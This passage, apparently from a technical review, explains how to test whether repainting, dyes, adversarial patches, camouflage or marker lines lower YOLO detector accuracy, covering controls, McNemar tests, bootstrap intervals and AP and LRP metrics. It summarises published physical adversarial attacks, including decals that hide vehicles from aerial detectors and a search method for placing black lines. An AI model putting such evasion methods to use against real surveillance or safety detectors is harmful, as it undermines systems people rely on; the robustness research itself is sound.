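The evidence from a model factory is harder to interpret. *YOLO-based Object Detection in Industry 4.0 Fischertechnik Model Environment* (Schneidereit, Mansouri Yarahmadi and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs of red, blue and white workpieces moving through a toy production line that is itself mostly red and blue. The three colours appeared equally often, 400 times each in 700 photographs. The team trained small and large versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and the red pieces always had the lowest AP50. On a stricter measure that also requires well-placed boxes, the best model scored around 70% for red and about 80% or more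 for blue and white.

Schneidereit and colleagues attribute the red pieces' lower score to their similarity to the factory. Yet the blue pieces did well despite the blue machinery, perhaps because the red pieces match their surroundings more closely. The three classes also differ only in colour, and mislabelling a red piece as blue would lower the score for red whatever the background. The experiment shows that red pieces were harder for the detector in this setting, but it does not establish the cause.

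Comparing a detector's scores on photographs sorted by colour can be misleading, because the groups may also differ in other ways. In *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a comparison of underwater detectors that includes YOLO26, scores were more than 20 mAP points higher on bluish images than on naturally coloured ones, although the training set contained fewer bluish images. The likely reason is that the water was clearer, since about 60% of the bluish images had high visibility, compared with 10% of all images.

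Adding a colour cast to the same photographs avoids this problem. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLOv8 to YOLOv12 this way, using simulated blue and green water, and identified noise as the main weakness of the best model, YOLOv12. But the blue cast was probably mild. With the example settings in the paper, even the strongest version moves the yellow surface's hue only from 50° to about 58°, so a detector's tolerance of such a cast would be little evidence of how it would handle a repainted object.

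The best evidence on whether networks rely on an object's typical colour comes from classifiers. The review *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* summarises experiments by Buhrmester and co-workers, who trained networks on colour images and tested them on greyscale ones. Removing colour had little effect on recognising people. It raised the error rate by about 8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and did more harm on collections with more colour-dependent classes. The losses were largest for classes defined mainly by their colour. The unfamiliarity of greyscale images could explain a general drop, but it doesn't readily explain why some classes suffered much more than others.

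That supports the hypothesis for objects that lose their colour, but it is still an inference for fruit and road signs in the wrong colour, and for YOLO in particular. To test it directly, researchers could recolour objects from many classes in the same way and check whether accuracy falls more for classes whose colour was more consistent in the training images.

**Cars and other classes of many colours.** The VisDrone result fits the prediction that these classes are affected least, but it averages over all of VisDrone's classes. The pedestrians in KITTI fit the prediction less well, because greyscale lowered their average precision by 0.06 even though clothing comes in every colour. Unfamiliar input, weaker outlines or the loss of skin colour could each be responsible, and only a detector trained in greyscale would help to tell these causes apart.

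ColorSense also complicates the prediction, because the gap between matching and contrasting colours was larger for land vehicles than for objects in general. The findings are compatible. Colour does little to distinguish cars from other objects, but a grey car on a grey road is still harder to see than a red one. The effect of respraying a car should therefore depend more on how closely the new colour matches the background than on how unusual it is. No experiment described here has tested this by recolouring the same car against several backgrounds.

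## Designing a painting test that isolates colour

A tester can measure the effect of real paint by photographing an object before and after painting it. Paint changes gloss and markings as well as colour, and the camera or light may also change between the two photographs, so the test needs comparisons that vary only one of these factors at a time.

### Detector, objects and colours

The tester should choose the detector first, because the result applies only to the model tested. The detector's version, weights, output head, input size and confidence threshold should stay the same throughout. A test of a deployed system should use that system's own model. A claim about YOLO in general needs several models, including a current one. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared published attacks on 48 detectors in a driving simulator. The YOLO models, from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8, were among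 the hardest to fool. A test on YOLOv2 alone could therefore exaggerate the danger to a newer system.

The tester also needs to know which colours the training photographs contained and whether the training software shifted the hues of those photographs. The test objects should not appear in them. A detector that has learned one specific red car may miss it after a respray, even if it detects green cars well in general.

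The number of separate objects matters more than the number of photographs. For example, forty mugs photographed once each are better evidence about mugs than one mug photographed forty times. The objects should be neither too easy nor too hard to detect. If the detector finds every untreated object with a confidence of 0.95, paint may lower the scores substantially without causing any misses, so the tester should record confidence scores as well as misses. If the detector already misses most of the untreated objects, paint can cause new misses in only the few it detects.

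Scale models make it affordable to paint many vehicles. An object of length L at distance d spans about f × L / d pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A 1:12 model of a 4.8-metre car is 0.4 metres long, so it spans as many pixels at 2 metres as the real car does at 24. Shrestha and colleagues used this relation to photograph die-cast vehicles from the equivalent of a drone's altitude. They caution that the relation doesn't extend to surface finish or how materials reflect light, so a model is a poor guide to the effect of gloss.

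The tester should list at least two colours before painting anything. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) compared car colours across ten models, including versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, and found no colour that was best or worst for every type of car. A useful list has a colour that is common for the class, a rare one, and one with the same luminance as the original paint.

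### Camera, light and background

A tripod and marks on the floor keep the camera and object in the same places before and after painting. According to Lian and colleagues, published comparisons often fail to match the viewing angle and shadows, both of which can affect a network's output.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, fixed a flat screen to life-size cardboard cut-outs of people to show each pattern in exactly the same place. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down. The detector's scores generally fell with distance even when the screen was blank, so every camera position needs its own photograph of the untreated object. Because a screen gives off light, it can't replace a painted surface, but it is a quick way to compare patterns before printing them.

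Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, fixed the camera's white balance, exposure and focus by hand. They placed a green vase behind a clear plastic sheet, attached small printed patches to the sheet and took 500 frames of each arrangement. With one computed patch in the centre and the vase 5 inches (13 cm) behind it, YOLOv2 detected the vase in 20 of 500 frames under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under an LED bulb. Changing the bulb along with the patch could therefore have made an effect of the light look like an effect of the patch.

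Manual exposure isolates the effect of the paint, because automatic exposure would partly compensate for a darker coat. But a deployed camera may well use automatic exposure, so a second set of photographs taken with the normal settings shows what the detector would receive in practice.

The tester should use at least two backgrounds, one similar to the new colour and one that contrasts with it. If the detector misses a green car only in front of a hedge, the likely cause is low contrast. If it also misses the car in front of a pale wall, the unusual colour is a more likely explanation.

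### Five conditions and a greyscale rerun

A full test has five conditions, each of which needs a suitable comparison:

| Condition | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | The same object, untreated, in a later session | Ordinary variation between sessions |
| Coated in the original colour | Untreated | Gloss, texture and covered markings |
| One uniform new colour | Coated in the original colour | New hue, purity and brightness |
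| Computed pattern's colours, arranged at random | One uniform new colour | Added edges and a mixture of colours |
| Computed pattern | Random arrangement | The arrangement that the algorithm chose |

All the coats should have the same finish and thickness and cover the same area. For a transparent dye, a colourless version of the same liquid is a better control than dye in the original colour, because dyeing a red shirt red would darken it. A test of ordinary paint can leave out the last two conditions.

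*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why blank and random controls matter. The researchers digitally pasted a square patch, covering less than 6% of the image, into the top left corner of photographs, away from the objects that YOLOv2 had to find. mAP was 76.04% without a patch, 76.33% with a plain white patch and 76.20% with a patch of random noise, so covering that corner did no harm. A computed patch cut mAP to 55.42%, and the two controls show that this loss came from the arrangement of the colours.

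The team computed that patch separately for each photograph, which favours the attacker. When they computed patches on half of the photographs and tested them on the other half, mAP still fell from 76.85% to 56.24%.

A blank patch on or in front of an object can lower detection because it hides part of the object. In Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's experiment, a white paper square lowered the detection rate by an average of 24 percentage points, while one of their three computed patches lowered it by 14 points and the best by 54. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports that random patterns on cars lowered the detector's object scores, though computed patterns lowered them further. A control therefore has to be the same size as the treatment and in the same place.

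Random patterns can account for much of the apparent success of a computed one. *CNCA* (2024) compared paint schemes on a simulated car, using YOLOv3. AP50 was 0.712 with normal paint, 0.642 with random camouflage and 0.485 with the study's computed camouflage. Random camouflage therefore lowered AP50 by 0.070, about 31% of the 0.227 lost with the computed camouflage. An older computed pattern that covered only part of the car lowered AP50 less than the random one. On real scale models, AP50 fell from 0.705 with normal paint to 0.363 with computed camouflage, but the study did not test a random pattern on them, so we don't know how much of that larger drop an ordinary busy pattern would have caused.

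An ordinary design can account for an even larger share of a computed decal's success. In simulated aerial images, Shrestha and colleagues found that YOLOv8 stopped detecting 6.3% of vehicles when they carried one computed decal and 3.7% when they carried an ordinary design of the same size. Across the four detectors they tested, the share ranged from about a third to nine tenths.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses a control that matches the treatment particularly closely. The study covered the clothes of computer-rendered people with angular patches of colour, and the algorithm could change only the positions of the points that defined the patches. Random patterns with the same palette and number of points gave an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70, while computed ones gave 0.26 to 0.29. Swapping in another palette while keeping the computed layout restored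 the score to about the random level, so the effect depended on the combination of colours and layout. The comparison did not include the people's original clothes, so the effect of the random patterns themselves is unclear. The study used three random patterns for each palette, which reduced the risk that one unusually harmful or harmless pattern would distort the comparison.

Repainting an object usually changes its brightness as well as its hue. Running the detector again on greyscale copies of the same photographs helps to separate the two effects. Suppose repainting 40 objects makes the detector miss 10 more of them in colour. If it misses only 2 more in greyscale, the change in brightness explains little of the loss, and hue is the more likely cause. If it also misses 10 more in greyscale, the change in brightness alone could explain the loss.

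The tester has to compare greyscale photographs from before and after painting, because removing the colour can lower detection by itself. Converting to grey can also weaken an outline that was clear in colour, so the paint with matching luminance is a useful second check.

Shrestha and colleagues ran a similar test with computed decals. They made three palettes with closely matched lightness and purity but different hues, and computed a decal from each. The success rates against a network that labels every pixel were 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Hue can therefore matter when brightness hardly changes, although the team used only one decal per palette and did not run this comparison on YOLO.

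### Comparing the same objects before and after

Photographing the same objects before and after painting removes differences between objects from the comparison. Suppose a tester does this with 40 objects and gets the following results:

| | Found after painting | Missed after painting |
|---|---|---|
| **Found before painting** | 22 | 12 |
| **Missed before painting** | 2 | 4 |

The detector found 34 objects before painting and 24 afterwards, so detection fell from 85% to 60%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 14 objects whose result changed. If painting had no effect, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability that 2 or fewer of 14 tosses come up heads is

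(1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.0065

Doubling this probability to include an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.013, so a split this uneven would be rare if painting had no effect.

The p-value doesn't give the size of the effect. The best estimate is a fall of 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 8 to 42 points. Forty objects are therefore enough to suggest that painting made a difference, but too few to tell a modest effect from a very large one.

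*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions of the test and found the exact one too cautious. It favours the mid-p version, which gives less weight to the observed result when adding up the probabilities. Here the mid-p version gives about 0.007. With 20 or more changed objects, a tester can use a simpler approximation, which divides the squared difference between the two counts of changed objects by the sum of the counts. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the mid-p version when there are fewer than 20. The tester should choose a version before seeing the results.

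The fall from 85% to 60% includes every effect of painting, such as covering markings. To isolate colour, the tester can first coat the objects in their original colour and photograph them, then repaint them in the new colour and photograph them again. If detection is 80% after the first coat and 60% after the second, the change of colour accounts for 20 of the 25 points. The tester would then apply McNemar's test to the two coated conditions. Photographing a few unpainted objects in every session would reveal any drift in the light or the camera.

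Many attack studies count only the objects that the detector found before the attack. In the example, this gives a success rate of 12 out of 34, or 35%, and leaves out the two objects that the detector found only after painting. The detector would also miss some borderline objects in a second photograph even without paint. Studies that report this rate should therefore also calculate it for untreated or control-coated objects.

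### Why video frames are not separate trials

A video can provide hundreds of frames of each painted object, but they all share the same paint, lighting and setting. Treating them as independent is an error called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%.

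Counting repeated frames as independent results can make the p-value far smaller. Suppose the tester in the example takes ten frames of each object before painting and ten after, and the ten frames in each set always agree. The counts of changed results rise from 12 and 2 to 120 and 20, and the p-value falls from 0.013 to about 10⁻¹⁸, although the tester has tested no new objects.

Real frames can agree almost as closely. In 53 of Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's 80 runs with a patch, the 500 frames produced either no detections or exactly 500, so each of those runs was closer to one independent observation than to 500.

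*Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) reports that a printed computed patch succeeded in 95.9% of frames and a random-pixel patch of the same size in 3.7%. The random patch is a good control, and the gap is too large to be explained by a few unusual frames. But the videos, of about 80 frames each, showed only two toy cars, so they provide little evidence of how much the result would vary between cars.

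*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* explains that only repeating the treatment on new experimental units increases the sample size. In a painting test, the unit is normally the painted object, so extra video frames of the same object don't increase the sample size. The tester can reduce each video to one result, such as whether the detector found the object in at least half of the frames, and then compare objects. Photographs from several distances and angles show where the effect occurs, but they don't increase the sample size either.

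Shrestha and colleagues accounted for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole vehicles instead of individual images. Their physical test shows how much one camera position can influence an average. Across 21 pairs of photographs from seven positions, the decal lowered confidence by a mean of 0.024. The mean drop was 0.150 at one position and no more than about 0.011 at each of the other six. Without the unusual position, the overall mean drop was 0.003.

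In all 21 pairs, the detector still found the vehicle when it carried the decal. If a decal fails to hide the vehicle in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 13.3% for 21 trials. But the photographs came from only seven positions and two model vehicles. If each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to 35%, so the test can't rule out a decal that hides the vehicle about a third of the time.

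### How a painting test goes wrong

Some mistakes exaggerate the effect of colour and others hide it:

| Mistake | Effect on the measured loss |
|---|---|
| Camera farther away or at a worse angle after painting | Too large |
| Camera closer or at a better angle after painting | Too small |
| Automatic exposure brightens a darker coat | Usually too small |
| Dimmer light after painting, with fixed exposure | Usually too large |
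| Paint covers lettering or panel lines | Usually too large |
| Labeller knows which objects are painted | Either direction |
| Tester picks the colours after seeing the results | Too large |

Small random camera movements don't favour either condition, but they make more objects switch between found and missed, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

Labelling errors can distort the measured effect of colour, because a person usually draws the boxes that count as correct. A labeller who can hardly see a green car against a hedge may leave it out, so the detector's miss doesn't count and the colour's effect looks too small. The effect can also look too large if the labeller draws a careless box around a painted car, because a good prediction may then overlap the box too little to count as correct. If the camera and object stay fixed, the simplest remedy is to draw each box on the photograph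 of the unpainted object and copy it to the painted one. Otherwise, someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should draw the boxes, following written rules about which objects to include.

Bagley and colleagues avoided manual labels in their digital test by treating the detector's predictions on the clean images as correct, so the clean score was 100% by definition. This method measures changes in the detector's output, but it leaves out any people the detector missed in the clean images.

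Choosing colours after seeing the results is a form of p-hacking, which *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* defines as taking inappropriate steps, deliberately or not, to obtain a significant result. If a tester runs a separate test on each of ten colours that have no effect, using the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance that at least one appears to work can be as high as 40%. Dividing the threshold by the number of colours, to get 0.005, corrects for this. The result of 0.013 in the example would then not be significant if it came from the worst of ten colours. A more convincing check is to paint the apparently harmful colour on a new set of objects.

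Leaving out photographs after seeing the results can bias a test in the same way. Shrestha and colleagues took 24 pairs of photographs but based their upper limit on 21, and one of the three excluded pairs contained the only successful attack. They report that success and explain the exclusion by the camera's equivalent altitude, which was below the range they had simulated.

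## Scoring the loss with mean average precision

A count of found and missed objects depends on one confidence threshold and leaves out false detections. Most studies of object detectors therefore report average precision (AP), which accounts for both missed objects and false detections over a wide range of thresholds, or the mean of AP over several classes (mAP). AP works well for comparing detectors, but in a painting test it can fail to reflect an important effect, because a deployed system uses a single threshold and AP isn't tied to any particular one.

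### From boxes to average precision

The evaluation software scores one class at a time. It takes the predicted boxes in order of confidence, highest first, and compares each with the labelled objects in the same photograph. A box is correct if its IoU with an object not yet matched to a box is at least 0.5. Any other box is a false detection, including a second box around an object that is already matched. Objects still unmatched at the end are misses.

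The software then puts the boxes from all the photographs into one list, ranked by confidence. After each box it calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all labelled objects found so far. Suppose a tester photographs five cars before and after painting them. Before painting, the detector finds all five cars and makes one false detection. After painting, it finds two cars and makes two false detections.

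| Rank | Untreated | Precision | Recall | Painted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.20 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.40 | False | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.60 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.80 | False | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | False | 0.80 | 0.80 | | | |
| 6 | Correct | 0.83 | 1.00 | | | |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives it as a sum:

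AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision after box n. A false box adds no recall, so its own term is zero, but it lowers the precision of the correct boxes below it. For the five cars:

Untreated: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.967

Painted: 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.333

AP fell by 63 percentage points, or 66% of the original score. Most of the drop comes from the three missed cars. Even without the two false boxes, AP on the painted cars would have been only 0.400.

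Evaluation software usually smooths the curve first, replacing each precision with the highest precision at the same or a higher recall. Smoothing doesn't change the example, but if a list began with one false box followed by two correct ones, it would raise the precision at the first correct box from 0.50 to 0.67.

The example uses every step of the smoothed curve, a method called all-point interpolation. Other versions sample the curve at fixed recall values. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2007 PASCAL VOC contest used 11 values and COCO uses 101. With 11 values, the painted cars would score 0.394 and the drop would shrink to 58 points. With 101, they would score 0.340.

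Current YOLO software also samples at 101 values. Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics* states that this rule began with version 8.4.219 and warns that earlier versions can give the same weights slightly different scores. A tester should therefore use the same version to score photographs taken before and after painting.

### Box quality and class averages

AP50 is the AP at an IoU limit of 0.50, as in the example. AP50–95 is the average of the ten APs at limits of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95. Ultralytics uses AP50–95 averaged over classes as the main accuracy figure in its model tables.

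AP50 and AP50–95 can score the same paint very differently. Suppose the detector finds every car before and after painting, with no false detections, but the IoU of its boxes falls from 0.87 to 0.67. The boxes now pass four of the ten IoU limits instead of eight, so AP50–95 falls from 0.80 to 0.40, while AP50 stays at 1.00. The Ultralytics software doesn't print an IoU score, so a widening gap between the two measures is the main sign of badly placed boxes in its results.

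Averaging over classes can make a large effect look small. If a test set has 20 classes and the tester repaints only the cars, a fall of 0.633 in the AP for cars lowers mAP by about 0.03, so the tester should report the AP for cars.

The average can also leave out false detections caused by wrong labels. If the detector labels a painted car "truck", that counts as a missed car and a false truck detection. But the Ultralytics average includes only classes with labelled objects in the test set, so if the set has no real trucks, only the missed car affects the score.

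The names of these measures vary between papers. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for an average over classes at one IoU limit and "mAP" for an average over several limits. Lian and colleagues describe the 50 in "mAP50" as a confidence threshold, although it normally means an IoU of 0.50. They recommend averaging from 0.50 to 0.95 to capture falls in confidence that don't cross the threshold. With the usual meaning, that average reflects looser boxes but may not change when confidence falls.

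### How AP can stay the same while the system misses every object

AP depends on the order of the confidence scores and not on their size. Suppose paint divides every score in the untreated example by four:

| | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | False | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Painted | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

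The order hasn't changed, so AP is 0.967 in both rows. But a system with a threshold of 0.25 finds all five cars before painting and none afterwards. Oksuz and colleagues point out that even scores of 0.01 would give the same AP if the order stayed the same.

Real paint is unlikely to lower every score by the same factor, because it may not change the scores of false detections in the background. Suppose the false box stays at 0.40 and paint lowers the five cars to between 0.30 and 0.35. The false box then ranks first and AP falls to 0.833, but a system with a threshold of 0.25 still finds every car. AP can therefore overstate the practical effect of paint as well as understate it.

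*Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture of Scale* (2026) reports an example of such reordering in detectors that accept class names as free text. Rescaling the scores moved small objects up the list relative to large ones but kept the order within each group. AP for the two groups together fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because more false detections of small objects moved up too.

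The ranked list also contains many boxes that a deployed system would discard. Ultralytics validation includes every box with a confidence of at least 0.001 by default, so a painted car with a score of 0.02 can count as found. On COCO, the smallest YOLO26 model has an mAP50–95 of 0.402 with the default minimum and 0.336 with a minimum of 0.25. If a tester used 0.001 for the untreated photographs and 0.25 for the painted ones, the change of setting alone could lower mAP by several points.

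The precision and recall that Ultralytics prints don't solve this problem. The software reports both at the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, which balances precision and recall, and it recalculates that threshold in each run. In the example with scores divided by four, the threshold would fall along with the scores, and the printed recall could stay at 100% while the deployed system found nothing. The tester has to fix the threshold at the deployed value and count the misses there.

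### Choosing a measure for the question

A painting test can use several measures, each suited to a different question:

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| AP50 | How well do correct boxes rank above false ones? | A general fall in confidence |
| AP50–95 | How well do the boxes rank, and how closely do they fit? | A general fall in confidence |
| Recall at the deployed threshold | How many of the objects would the system find? | False detections |
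| Share of frames missed | For how much of a video would the system lose the object? | Whether the misses are consecutive |
| Attack success rate | How often did the attack cause the intended failure? | Other kinds of failure |
| Mean confidence | How far did the scores move? | Whether any object crossed the threshold |

For most painting tests, recall at the deployed threshold should come first, since the practical question is usually whether the system still finds the object. Lian and colleagues also prefer recall to precision-based measures for physical attacks, because one minus recall is the share of objects missed. Recall doesn't measure false detections, so the tester should count those separately.

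The share of frames missed suits video, but it does not show how the misses are spread over time. In a ten-second video at 30 frames a second, 30 missed frames are 10% of the total whether they are scattered or form one continuous second. A tracking system might bridge the scattered gaps but lose the object during the long one. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related measure, the image-level blind degree, which is the share of images with at least one detection above the threshold. A lower blind degree means a stronger attack, although the name suggests the opposite.

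Attack success rates are the hardest to compare. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study that counts an attack as successful only when it removes every box from the image. Lian and colleagues define the rate as the relative drop in any chosen measure, or 1 − (attacked score / clean score). If the five cars in the example were all in one photograph, the success rate would be 0% under the first definition. Under the second, it would be 60% for recall and 66% for AP.

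In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found similar differences in matching rules, so a success rate is of little use without its definition. One study of wrong labels accepts boxes with an IoU above 0.3, while a study of vanishing objects requires an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that differs between detectors.

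Mean confidence has to include the objects the detector misses. Suppose it detects five cars before painting, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and only two afterwards, at 0.85 and 0.75. The average over detected cars rises from 0.62 to 0.80, even though the detector now misses three. Counting each missed car as zero gives an average of 0.32.

*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) notes that most deep-learning detectors are poorly calibrated, so boxes with a confidence score of 0.6 are not necessarily correct 60% of the time. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 in one detector may therefore matter less than a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in another.

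### Whether accuracy measures the strength of an attack

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, argue that mAP is the wrong measure for attacks. It can be zero when an attack hides every object and also when an attack fills the image with false boxes. It doesn't distinguish a wrong label with a confidence of 99% from one with 60%. It also mixes the harm from the attack with mistakes that the detector made on the clean image:

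total error = (attacked output − clean output) + (clean output − correct output)

Only the first bracket measures the attack, so Wu and colleagues track the change in confidence, the number of boxes and the share of boxes that stay in the same place.

Their own attack computes a disturbance for the whole image and inserts it between a USB camera and the detector to create false boxes. During the computation, the false boxes kept moving from one step to the next, but mAP stayed at zero and so did not reflect this instability. The team made the steps smaller over time and used a different loss function from an older attack. In the simulated town where they computed the disturbance, their version produced an average of 346 boxes, compared with 2.7 for the older one.

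For paint, the objection about earlier mistakes is the least serious, because photographs of the same objects before painting show what the detector already got wrong. The objection about confidence applies fully. The alternative measures also have a weakness, because they count any change in the detector's output as an effect of the attack. If the detector finds a car only after it is painted, its output has improved, but only correct labels can show that.

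Detectors with similar scores can make different errors, even without an attack. Oksuz and colleagues describe three imaginary detectors that all have an AP of 0.5. One finds half the objects and makes no false detections. Another finds every object but draws an extra box around each, and the third falls between them.

They propose the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error, which averages three kinds of penalty. Each miss and each false box adds a penalty of 1, and each correct box adds between 0 and 1, depending on how loosely it fits. If every correct box in the five-car example has an IoU of 0.8, its penalty is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Before painting, with five correct boxes and one false box, the lowest error at any threshold is (5 × 0.4 + 1) / 6 = 0.50. After painting, with two correct boxes, one false box and three misses, it is (2 × 0.4 + 1 + 3) / 6 = 0.80.

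The three parts of the LRP error show where the loss comes from. But Oksuz and colleagues search for the best threshold for each class, and repeating that search after the object is painted would hide a general fall in confidence, as AP does. A painting test should instead use the LRP error at the threshold the detector uses in deployment.

Winter and colleagues published their benchmark in February 2026 to compare attacks under the same conditions. Alongside mAP, it uses two measures that help to separate errors of position from errors of class:

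- **APloc** is AP with all classes merged into one. A car labelled "truck" still counts as correct if its box fits.
- **Classification success ratio (CSR)** is the share of all labelled objects that the detector finds and labels correctly.

The team trained its detectors on COCO, tested them on VOC2007 and required an IoU of 0.5. The losses for YOLOv3 differed greatly between attacks:

| Attack computed for YOLOv3 | Intended result | Relative drop in mAP | Relative drop in APloc | Relative drop in CSR |
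|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Wrong labels | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| OSFD | Any error | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| PhantomSponges | False boxes | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

Under EBAD, the detector still located many objects but gave them the wrong class, so APloc fell only from 79.6% to about 64%. A reader who saw only the mAP might think EBAD had hidden most objects. OSFD made the detector worse at both locating and classifying objects.

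CSR counts missed objects as well as wrong labels, because it divides by all labelled objects, so it isolates classification less cleanly than Winter and colleagues suggest. If a detector finds 80 of 100 cars in one paint but calls half of them trucks, and finds only 40 of 100 in another paint but labels them all correctly, CSR is 40% for both. The share of cars found under any label distinguishes the two paints, at 80% for the first and 40% for the second.

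The benchmark covers only digital changes spread over the whole image. Winter and colleagues excluded physical attacks because lighting, printing and camera angle are hard to reproduce. The benchmark's percentages therefore don't show how paint affects a detector, but tests on painted objects can use the same measures.

### Reading a reported drop

A relative drop is larger than the absolute drop unless the original score was 100%. A detector whose AP50 falls from 0.30 to 0.20 loses 33% of its score, but only 10 percentage points. A report should give the scores before and after the attack so that readers can calculate either figure.

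A report should also state the IoU threshold and the classes scored, because both can change the result as much as the paint does. The scoring software can also make a small difference. For the smallest YOLO26 model on COCO, Ultralytics' own mAP50–95 and the COCO-style score differ by about half a point, mainly because the two scoring methods differ in how they match boxes, how many boxes they allow per image and how they treat crowds.

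The loss in mAP also depends on the exact model. Winter and colleagues tested one attack on two implementations of YOLOv3 with similar clean scores. mAP fell from 78.7% to 1.9% on the targeted implementation and from 75.8% to 59.5% on the other.

The fewer objects a class has, the more one detection can change the score. COCO's 2017 validation set has 5,000 images but only nine toasters, so finding one more toaster raises recall for that class by 11 percentage points.

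A confidence interval shows how much the drop might vary with different objects. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues resampled images to compare the AP of competing methods in *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges* (2013). A painting test should resample whole objects instead, as Shrestha and colleagues did with their vehicles.

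With 40 cars, the software makes 40 random draws, putting each car back before the next, so some cars appear more than once and others not at all. Each car brings all its photographs from before and after painting, with every box in them, and a car drawn twice counts as two cars. The software ranks the boxes again, calculates AP for both conditions and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If a photograph contains several painted cars, the tester should resample them as a group.

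Drawing the same cars for both conditions matters because a sample with many hard-to-detect cars then lowers both scores but may hardly change the difference between them. Everingham and colleagues explain that intervals computed separately for two methods can overlap even when one method scores higher in every sample. They also warn against reading much into small differences. In the 2012 contest, the best detection method for a class was often statistically indistinguishable from another entry.

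The five-car example is too small to measure the loss in recall precisely. The detector lost three of the five cars after they were painted, so recall fell by 60 percentage points. Resampling the cars gives a 95% interval of 20 to 100 points, and bootstrap intervals from so few objects tend to be too narrow. If the detector had lost 30 of 50 cars, the interval would be about 46 to 74 points.

The interval covers only what the tester resampled. *PaintBench* (2026), a test of image-editing models, states that its intervals show how much an average might shift with different examples of the same tasks, not with a different choice of tasks. Similarly, resampling cars shows how much the drop might change with other cars of the same kind, but not with another colour, camera or version of YOLO.

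## What marker, paint, dyes and inks have done to detectors

Researchers have rarely coloured a real object with marker, paint, dye or ink and then tested a YOLO detector on it, and there appears to be no reliable test of ordinary paint or food dye. The published experiments used black lines, fluorescent ink and heat-sensitive dye. In most of them, an algorithm chose the marks or the pattern that the dye uncovered, so the results are better evidence about computed patterns than about colour.

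### Marker lines

In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues computed a few straight black lines for each photograph and checked whether they changed the label a YOLO model gave it. Four lines changed the label in 54.8% of cases and nine lines in 81.8%.

The model was YOLOv8n-cls, the smallest image classifier in the YOLOv8 family. It gives one label to the whole image and draws no boxes, so the experiment has no mAP and can't show whether a detector would miss a marked object. The team added the lines digitally to 500 photographs from ImageNet and counted those whose top label changed:

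| Maximum number of black lines | Photographs with a new top label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% |
| 4 | 54.8% |
| 9 | 81.8% |
| 12 | 87.8% |

With 500 photographs, the result for four lines has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The second, third and fourth lines added about 13 points each, but the tenth, eleventh and twelfth added only 2 points each.

Counting any changed label as a success is a lenient standard. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, and in one published example ten lines changed the predicted label from cockatoo to albatross. A detector trained on COCO would label both as "bird", so the same confusion would not count as an error.

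The search for line positions requires full access to the classifier's weights. It starts with ten random lines and calculates how much the classifier's output would change if each line's ends moved slightly. It keeps the most influential line and shifts it to lower the score of the original label. Then it adds ten more random lines, keeps the best two of the whole set, and continues up to the chosen maximum number of lines.

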